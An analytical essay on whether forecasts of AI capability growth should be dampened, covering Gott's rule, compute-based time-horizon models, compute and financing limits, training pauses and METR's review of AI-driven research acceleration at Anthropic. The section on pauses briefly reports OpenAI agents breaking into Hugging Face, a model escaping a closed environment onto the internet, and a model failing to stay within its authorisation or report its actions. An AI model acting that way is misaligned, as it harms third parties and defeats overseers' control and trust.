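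The astronomer J. Richard Gott published a version of this rule in 1993. It follows from assuming that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trend that is t years old will last at least another s years exactly when its total life is at least t + s years, meaning that this fraction is at most t/(t + s). Since all fractions are equally likely, the probability of this is also t/(t + s).

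This gives the AI trend that began in 2019 a 7/9 chance of lasting two more years, and so a 22% chance of ending within that time, the figure Alexander gives.

Alexander writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average". This is right for the median, because the rule gives the trend a 7/(7 + 7), or 50%, chance of lasting at least that long. The mean is infinite, because the probability of lasting longer falls so slowly that the trend has a 10% chance of continuing for another 63 years and a 1% chance of continuing for another 693. AI time horizons cannot plausibly keep doubling every few months for 693 years, so the rule clearly fails over very long periods, where physical limits matter. This failure makes little difference over the next five or ten years.

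### Averaging over possible breaks

The rule gives the chance of a break, and turning that into a forecast of growth requires an assumption about what happens afterwards. The simplest is that growth stops completely. The expected growth rate s years from now is then today's rate multiplied by 7/(7 + s), the chance that the trend is still running. Adding this up over T years gives

expected growth = 7 · ln(1 + T/7)

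measured in years of growth at today's rate, on a logarithmic scale. Over two years, the formula gives 1.76 years' worth of growth.

| Years ahead | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth without a break | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Expected growth | 0.93 | 1.76 | 3.77 | 6.2 | 9.4 |
| Reduction | 7% | 12% | 25% | 38% | 53% |

This forecast is dampened, since the expected growth rate falls each year. In the first year it resembles a damped trend with a φ of 0.88, but the dampening weakens over time, and φ reaches 0.94 by the tenth year. This happens because under Alexander's rule, the longer a trend has lasted, the less likely it is to break in any given year. The rule also puts no limit on total expected growth, unlike the model that McKenzie and Gardner used to justify the damped trend. In that model the chance of a break is constant, so with a φ of 0.88, total expected growth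 approaches a limit of about seven years' worth.

As in McKenzie and Gardner's model, the average across possible futures flattens gradually, although growth in each one continues at full speed until the break. If a quantity doubles every year until the break, there is a 58% chance that it will have grown 32-fold after five years. The dampened forecast is the average of 3.77 doublings, or about 14-fold growth, but there is only a 6% chance that the quantity will have grown between 10-fold and 20-fold.

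The dampened forecast is the best single number for minimising squared error on a logarithmic scale, but it is a poor answer to when AI will reach a certain level. If that level is two years away on the current trend, the rule gives a 78% chance of reaching it on time and, if growth stops for good at the break, a 22% chance of never reaching it. The dampened curve moves the date back by a few months, which matches neither outcome. For this kind of question, it is more informative to report the undampened date together with the probability of a break.

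### What the rule leaves out

The result depends heavily on when the trend began, and there is no neutral way to choose a start date. Alexander says AI had been improving dramatically since at least 2017, and calls 2019 a somewhat arbitrary start. He also says we should measure the trend's age from the last time it changed shape. By that standard, the ECI trend began only in April 2024, when it accelerated.

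| Start of the trend | Age in years | Chance of a break within two years | Reduction in expected growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 | 18% | 20% |
| 2019 | 7 | 22% | 25% |
| April 2024 | 2.5 | 44% | 45% |

The rule supports much stronger dampening if we use the latest date. It gives no way to decide which date is right, so someone who expects rapid progress can choose 2017 and a sceptic can choose 2024.

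The assumption that we are looking at a random moment is also doubtful. People start to ask how long a trend will last when it has become impressive or alarming, and trends may tend to reach that point at a particular stage. Sandberg and colleagues cite critiques by the physicist Carlton Caves and advise caution. They add that the rule shouldn't be applied to the height of a curve. A sigmoid spends most of its time near the bottom or top, so it is least likely to be found halfway up.

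Even if the rule gets the chance of a break right, a break can also speed growth up, as the one in April 2024 did. Suppose that growth after a break averages m times today's rate. Over five years, the expected growth is then

3.77 + m · (5 − 3.77)

If m is 0, growth stops and the reduction is 25%. If m is one half, the reduction is 12%. If growth is equally likely to stop or to double its pace, m is 1 and the expected growth is the same as without a break. The rule therefore supports dampening only if we also believe that breaks mostly slow growth. Gott's reasoning provides no support for that belief, and the short history of AI trends provides little.

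Finally, Alexander recommends the rule only for people who don't understand what drives the trend, and AI forecasters all understand at least part of it. They know roughly how many data centres are under construction and what they cost, though not how long researchers will keep finding ways around a shortage of training data. A 22% chance of a break in the next two years may be too high if developers have already secured the computing power for that period's growth. But if they can't pay for growth after that, a 58% chance that the trend survives for five years is too high.

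## Do limits on computing power, money and permission to train justify dampening?

Limits on computing power are a good reason to dampen AI forecasts from about 2028 onwards, but a poor one for 2027, because developers are already building most of the data centres that will open that year. Pauses in training have so far been too short to change the trend.

A general discount, such as a φ of 0.8 a year, shrinks growth on the same schedule whatever AI developers are doing. Dampening tied to a named input requires the forecaster to pick something that drives progress, estimate how strongly capability depends on it, and forecast that input separately. If the input keeps growing as before, so does the capability forecast. Moore revised his forecast this way in 1975, when he named the source of growth that was running out.

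For AI, the obvious input is compute, the computation developers use to train AI systems and run experiments on them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that trends in compute and investment are informative about the future because they follow from the economics of hardware and from bets investors make with their own money. They also warn that the influential models built on such trends have not been independently validated.

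### From compute to time horizon

The most explicit model for time horizons comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They noticed that OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons had both grown exponentially, at nearly the same rate. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A:

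Y = F(A · C)

A doubles when researchers find a way to get the same result from half the compute. How fast they find such improvements depends on E, the compute they have for experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate for A proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate stays constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so algorithms end up improving at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.

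If developers keep splitting their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, then

growth of Y = γ · (growth of C + growth of A) = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when A · C rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues treat γ as constant, since steady growth in compute could hardly have produced steady growth in time horizons otherwise. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to that of compute.

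Their rough estimates are 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β. If compute quadruples every year (two doublings), larger training runs add 0.454 × 2 = 0.91 doublings to the time horizon each year, and better algorithms add 0.95 times as much, or 0.86. The total is 1.77 doublings a year, or one about every seven months. If compute only doubles every year, both contributions halve and the doubling time becomes about fourteen months.

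Unlike a damped trend, this forecast has no ceiling. The doubling time lengthens only when compute growth slows, and then stays constant until compute growth changes again.

### Evidence for the model

Compute grew steadily with time, so we can't tell from the historical data which of the two drove progress. Wright's law and Moore's law were hard to tell apart for the same reason. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models were trained with different amounts of compute but nearly the same method. The researchers measured the Llama models' time horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the Qwen models' time horizons from other benchmarks.

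On logarithmic scales, a single slope fitted all 30 data points well (R² = 0.906), after allowing for different starting levels. The slope implies that ten times as much compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, though. This may be partly because every Llama model was trained on the same text, so the largest had too little data for their size. Correcting for this raised R² to 0.949.

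The test supports the link between training compute and the time horizon over about four orders of magnitude, though only in two model families. It does not measure whether better algorithms require more experimental compute, an assumption that accounts for about half of the predicted slowdown.

Growth since then has not been proportional to compute. If the time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's November results reportedly show, it grows tenfold a year. Under the model, that would require compute to grow about 14-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, which under the model would give the old seven-month doubling time. Either algorithms improved faster than the model allows, or developers gained from something it leaves out, such as letting AI systems use more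 compute on each task. If the extra growth lasts, a compute slowdown will matter less than the model predicts, but if it came from a one-off change, growth in time horizons could slow sharply even before growth in compute does.

### How long the delay would be

To turn the model into a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In this projection, compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. They assumed the 2029–2030 growth rate would continue after 2030. AI systems would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

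The delays differ so much because a slowdown affects only the growth that comes after it. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 arrives one year late, and one due at the start of 2032 arrives four years late. The 80% time horizon is shorter, so more of its growth to one month comes after the slowdown.

This also means that rapid progress in 2026 has removed much of the projected delay. The table below starts from the time horizons reported for autumn 2026 and assumes they double every 3.6 months until January 2028, then every 7.2 months. A working month is 167 hours and a working year is 2,000 hours.

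| Milestone | Starting time horizon | No slowdown | Growth halves in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month at 50% | 40 h | April 2027 | April 2027 |
| One year at 50% | 40 h | May 2028 | September 2028 |
| One month at 80%, from benchmarks | 9 h | Early 2028 | Early 2028 |
| One month at 80%, from Naam's estimate for real work | 16 min | Mid-2029 | Early 2031 |

Someone who trusts the benchmarks can almost ignore the slowdown for these milestones, but accepting Naam's much lower starting point makes the slowdown matter more, even with the same view of compute.

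The spending projection is also more than a year old. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. A larger budget shortens the delay if it postpones the slowdown. But if the eventual limit is the number of chips that factories can make, spending more now only means reaching that limit sooner, and the slowdown will be sharper.

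Diminishing returns would lengthen the delay. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, the fit to the Llama and Qwen data improved again (R² = 0.972), and the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. The best models reportedly reached a one-week time horizon in September 2026, so this more pessimistic forecast has already failed. However, faster algorithmic progress could have hidden the diminishing returns.

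### Do better algorithms need more compute?

The size of the slowdown depends heavily on this question. The middle column below follows the model of Whitfill and colleagues, and the right-hand column lets algorithms keep improving at their past rate however slowly compute grows:

| Yearly growth of compute | Doubling time if algorithms slow too | Doubling time if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 7 months | 7 months |
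| 3× | 9 months | 8 months |
| 2.5× | 10 months | 8 months |
| 2× | 14 months | 9 months |
| 1.3× | 36 months | 12 months |

The last row shows roughly what would happen if a developer's spending stopped growing, since AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. The values in the two columns are close for a mild slowdown but far apart for a severe one.

The truth probably lies between them, because researchers need compute to test ideas but also need time and colleagues. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that if human labour matters as well, and staff numbers keep growing, halving compute growth would cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The doubling time would then rise from seven months to just under 13.

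Their model also rules out AI systems that speed up AI research without needing more hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that a compute shortage may well not prevent such a speedup. If so, the slowdown could be smaller than in either column, or not happen at all.

### When compute growth has to slow

The leading developers' compute can't grow faster than the world's supply forever. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's triples, a combined share of 20% doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's.

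A slowdown in compute growth from 4× to 3× a year would barely change the doubling time, as the table shows. How long the world's supply of compute can keep tripling matters more. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world economy. For a developer's compute to keep growing fourfold a year without the developer taking a larger share of the supply, that spending would have to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth, but it doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly. Even constant spending would add to the stock of chips for years, and the chips would keep improving.

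The length of training runs is a smaller input with a clearer limit. Epoch AI finds that runs for leading language models have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because better chips and algorithms arrive in the meantime. On current trends, developers will reach that length around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but it would have grown 3.6-fold a year if runs had not lengthened and developers had not used more chips instead.

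Construction times could also slow growth gradually. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives these estimates of how long a developer has to wait at each scale:

| What the developer needs | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
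| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A new state-of-the-art chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors usually want to see what one round of spending earns before they pay for a much larger one, and longer lead times postpone that evidence. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate a developer would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035. The delay would lower average growth to about 1.5-fold a year.

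Spending has not slowed so far. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports in November 2026 that compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Developers have also found ways to get computing power sooner. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Anthropic later agreed to rent all of it. But renting existing data centres only gives a developer a larger share of the total computing power, so developers can't keep growing this way indefinitely.

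The total supply of computing capacity is growing more slowly than the leading developers' spending. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that chip-makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips. At individual sites, power seems to be a tighter limit than chips. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, but the record for power capacity has doubled only every ten, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

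Money doesn't seem to be the immediate limit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom, which profits from the chips, guaranteed most of the largest loan. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the guaranteed part, and still lent a riskier $4.5 billion without a guarantee at 8.5%. This evidence comes from one fast-growing company during a boom, and lenders might be less generous if revenue disappointed.

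Customers compete with researchers for the same chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in April 2026 that nearly $700 billion of yearly investment wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* considered a shortage likely if trends continued. If a developer gives a larger share of its chips to customers, its research compute could grow more slowly even while its total compute grows rapidly. Memory chips also limit how many AI systems can run at once. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier models, a range so wide that it's hard to say when memory will become a problem.

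Estimates of the physical limits on training are just as uncertain. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* put the largest training run that chip production would allow by 2030 at 5,000 to 300,000 times the size of GPT-4's. If training runs grew fivefold a year, they would reach the top of that range about two and a half years after the bottom.

A forecaster can still make a reasonable schedule from these figures. For example, a leading developer's compute might grow fourfold in 2027, threefold in 2028, 2.5-fold in 2029 and twofold in 2030. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, time-horizon growth would then fall to 79% of its 2027 rate in 2028, 66% in 2029 and 50% in 2030. A φ of 0.8 a year, applied from 2028, would give almost the same result. A general discount that started now would also lower the forecast for 2027, when this schedule has no shortage of compute.

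### Ord's case for slowing from 2027

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord expects compute to contribute less to progress even if developers can still buy more of it. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he explains that developers have used extra compute for pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text; reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for success; and inference, when it works on a user's task. All three give steady gains only if their inputs grow exponentially. He thinks gains from pre-training are slowing and gains from the other two soon will too.

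Reinforcement learning started with so little compute that developers could temporarily scale it up much faster than their total compute. Ord estimated in February 2026 that they could scale it up about tenfold before it used as much compute as pre-training. Suppose that pre-training takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 10. The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 110 to 200, which is less than double. The next raises it from 200 to 1,100. If temporary scaling of this kind explains why time horizons have recently grown faster than compute, growth in time horizons will slow when that scaling ends.

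Ord expected only a bit of slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He guessed scaling would matter about half as much as before, but he didn't claim progress would run at half speed. He also thought new kinds of scaling were possible, which could turn the long-run trend into a stack of S-curves, as with Moore's law.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens (fragments of text) in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's price per token was higher, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI also doubts Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute.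 Ord read the estimate off OpenAI charts that had no numbers on the compute axis, and better training methods can make performance improve much faster as compute grows.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that AI systems use more compute partly because they now complete larger tasks. Paying a person for a job that takes ten times as long also costs ten times as much, so a rising cost per task doesn't by itself make AI uneconomical.

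Prices since then support the reply. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, scored 57 on a broad index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-6 Astra had reached the same level in September at $6.24 per task, compared with $1.01 for Sol. Cheap models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use, so the true saving is probably smaller.

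But cheaper access to existing capabilities doesn't guarantee that new ones will keep arriving at the same pace. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* argues more directly that, even if investment levels off, algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, together equivalent to a 4.2-fold annual increase in compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress would slow along with compute growth, and the combined increase would be only about 1.9-fold. The disagreement between Ord and his critics therefore depends partly on whether algorithmic progress needs ever more compute. The rapid progress of 2026 doesn't settle this, because Ord predicted little slowing that year.

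### Pauses and delayed releases

Developers can also slow down on purpose. OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models because one of them had got onto the internet from a supposedly closed environment. Training resumed on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

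The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If OpenAI had made no progress at all on those days, and its time horizon otherwise doubled every 3.6 months, the time horizon would now be about 15% shorter than without the pauses. METR couldn't detect a difference that small. A single pause delays growth without slowing it afterward. Pauses would have to recur to lengthen the doubling time, and even an 11-day halt every quarter would raise it only from 3.6 months to 4.1.

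The best available model can keep improving while one company waits. Mynavi News notes that after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it on some coding benchmarks and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it on Artificial Analysis's index.

A delayed release is weaker evidence of slowing than a training pause. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. OpenAI didn't cite a lack of capability, and it released the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17.

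METR's trend uses release dates, so delaying releases can slow the trend while capability inside the companies keeps growing. If every developer began to hold models back for six months, the trend would flatten for a while, then continue at its old pace, six months behind. A forecaster therefore needs to specify whether a forecast covers only models the public can use or also unreleased ones.

Some precautions last longer than a pause. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access and used a vast amount of compute to search for weaknesses in its own systems. Training offline may hold back skills that need the live web. Reserving a fixed share of compute for safety has a more limited effect. If a developer whose compute quadruples every year permanently diverted a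 fifth of it, it would fall about two months behind its previous path and then grow as fast as before.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that it would make sense to pace development, but their actions since October give little reason to forecast a slowdown. OpenAI has resumed training and released a stronger model, and both companies' compute spending was still growing rapidly in November. A binding agreement among all the leading developers would give more reason to forecast a slowdown, and an alarming forecast could help bring about such an agreement.

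For now, it makes more sense to treat a long halt as a possible break in the trend than to lower every year's growth in advance. A 20% chance of a one-year halt before some milestone moves the average arrival date back by about two and a half months but leaves the most likely date unchanged.

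## Would dampening be wrong if AI speeds up AI research?

Dampening would be wrong if AI's help with research grows faster than the research gets harder. Capability would then grow faster and faster, so forecasters would need to raise the extrapolated trend rather than dampen it. METR's investigation at Anthropic in autumn 2026 suggests that AI is already speeding up research there, but not that each gain in capability will bring a bigger speed-up than the last.

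### How the feedback would work

AI developers use their own systems to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. Better systems do more of this work, so researchers find improvements sooner and build them into the next system. Growth in AI capability could therefore cause more growth, whereas epidemics slowed because growth in cases made people change their behaviour.

Suppose the time horizon takes four months to double, and each later doubling takes 8% less time than the one before. After two years, it will have doubled 7.8 times. A forecaster who assumed a constant doubling time would have predicted six doublings, and one who dampened growth with a φ of 0.9 per four months would have predicted 4.2. The undampened forecast would be too low by a factor of 3.6, and the dampened one by a factor of 12.

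However, the pace of progress may rise and then level off. If AI assistance cuts the doubling time from eight months to four and it then stays there, the trend is exponential again, but steeper. A forecast based on growth measured after the change already includes the speed-up, so only a further increase in the pace would justify bending it upwards.

### The parameter d

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has built a model in which doubling times can shrink or lengthen. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts several milestones, including the automated coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. A parameter called d sets how long each doubling of the time horizon takes compared with the one before. If the first takes T months, n doublings take

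T · (1 + d + d² + … + d^(n−1)) = T · (1 − d^n)/(1 − d)

When d is below 1, infinitely many doublings fit into T/(1 − d) months. With a first doubling of four months, that is 50 months for d = 0.92 and about 27 for d = 0.85. Solving for the time horizon after t months gives

time horizon = starting value · (1 + (d − 1) · t/T)^(ln 2 / ln d)

When d is above 1, this is a power of time. For d = 1.1 the exponent is about 7.3, so growth keeps slowing in percentage terms but never reaches a ceiling. It is the same curve as the generalised-growth model of epidemics, with d = 2^(1−p), and the average p of 0.6 for Ebola corresponds to a d of 1.32. The damped trend, by contrast, does have a ceiling, which is nine doublings in the last row here:

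| Doublings after | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.85 | 3.7 | 14.2 | infinite | infinite |
| d = 0.92 | 3.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 38.6 |
| d = 1 (exponential) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| d = 1.1 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.9 per four months | 2.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

The table assumes steady progress in the inputs. In the model, d applies to effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency. If d is below 1, each doubling of the time horizon needs less extra effective compute than the last, so time horizons could grow superexponentially even if AI didn't help researchers. If AI does help, effective compute grows faster, and doubling times could shrink even if d is 1. A low d and the feedback from AI research are therefore separate reasons to expect acceleration, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

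### How much depends on d

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened its estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one. If the time horizon is 9 hours in October 2026, as estimated from ECI scores, and the first doubling takes four months, the horizon would reach one working year in May 2028 with a d of 0.85, October 2028 with 0.92, May 2029 with 1 and June 2030 with 1.1.

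These dates are only two years apart, but the gap grows quickly for milestones further away, and the full model also allows for slower growth in compute. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the choice of d could move the date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The date of superintelligence, defined in the model as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, is just as sensitive. With the default settings in early 2026, raising d from 0.92 to 1 moved that date from July 2034 to after 2045. With settings chosen to give an early date, raising d from 0.85 to 1 moved it from December 2027 to November 2034.

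The main argument for a d below 1 is that a fully general AI would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential can never reach. Todd gives a more practical version in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*. An AI that has learned to plan and correct its own errors over several weeks should be able to use the same skills over several months, so going from one month to two may be easier than from one hour to two.

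A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that even a superintelligence is a finite system, so its time horizon could pass 1,000 or 10,000 years and still be finite. The project agreed that exponentials are much more common than superexponentials, but thought METR's trend was an exception.

An AI's time horizon also depends on how often it makes mistakes it can't recover from. Suppose an AI has a 2.5% chance of making one for each hour a task would take a human. It then has an 80% chance of finishing a task that would take a human about 9 hours. Halving the error rate doubles that length to about 18 hours, and only an error rate of zero would make it infinite. If developers keep halving the error rate at regular intervals, d stays at 1. But if long tasks are hard mainly because they require skills that AI lacks, learning those skills could make the time horizon jump. METR's longer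 tasks have more steps and also require more skill, so it is hard to separate the two explanations using its data.

A main author of the original time-horizon study, writing for METR, says there is little data on how superexponential future growth will be. Moss's comparison showed the same problem, since four differently shaped curves fitted the past about equally well. METR's simpler model doesn't rely on d and has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model, but having fewer parameters doesn't remove the uncertainty about future growth.

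The AI Futures Project has since looked for other ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that disagreements about superexponential growth lead to very different predictions, and that it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals, so an uplift of 1.5 would grow to 2, then 3, then 5. Uplift is a more direct measure of AI's contribution to development, but it is hard to measure, and the forecast still relies on extrapolation.

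### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most direct evidence of feedback comes from one company, Anthropic. METR staff examined its research from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to the AI newsletter thezvi, which quotes METR's findings at length, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic improvements, training compute and headcount, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

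METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering the other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

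METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra pace by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI's share of the increase is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

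Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say that it had relied on this evidence, but not what the evidence was. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but thought it was hard to say exactly how much.

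METR had no obvious incentive to exaggerate. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. But METR's own staff disagreed about some of the findings, and much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. The result is an informed judgment by people who saw the data, so it deserves much more weight than a guess but less than a published measurement.

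### How solid is the doubling?

The estimate depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other methods gave anything from 1.1 times the old pace, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times. Lorica also notes that including models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4.

The index also mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate progress in other work. Naam, for example, finds much slower growth in the tasks AI can do reliably inside OpenAI. According to Infobae, METR also worries that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. But METR thinks it could have underestimated the speed-up if AI is about to take over more research tasks.

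A single large improvement could explain part of the steeper line. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. This fitted the data quite well. If so, Anthropic now gains about 24 points a year instead of 29, and a forecaster who extended the steeper line would count a one-off gain as if it happened every year.

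Anthropic's own estimates were mostly lower. Thezvi reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7, before METR added newer unreleased models to the data. Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July. Anthropic and METR therefore disagreed more about the size of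 the acceleration than about whether it was happening.

Employees reported a far greater effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that staff using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. After an earlier review, METR (2026) had recommended that Anthropic survey more people, reword its questions and offer more detailed answer options.

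Still, a large speed-up for individuals is compatible with a twofold speed-up for the company. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, explains this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both better algorithms and growth in training compute. If algorithms normally supply half of the progress, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If they supply two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough.

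Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour. She raises her estimate to about tenfold because several months of faster progress have used up some of the easier ideas. This is close to what employees reported, but both figures are too uncertain for the match to be strong evidence.

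### More compute for experiments

Cotra's calculation assumes that researchers don't get extra compute as AI makes them more productive. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had strong reason to give them more. A researcher with ten times as many ideas can't learn much from them without running more experiments. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle whether Anthropic did so, because a company can run more experiments without increasing the training compute for its main models any faster.

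Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

AI would have to multiply labour by 7.4 to triple the pace with labour alone. If experimental compute also triples relative to its previous path, tripling labour is enough. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, instead of 80%, after allowing for compute that grows along with AI's help. With that smaller share, if the total pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would account for less than a 1.45-fold speed-up.

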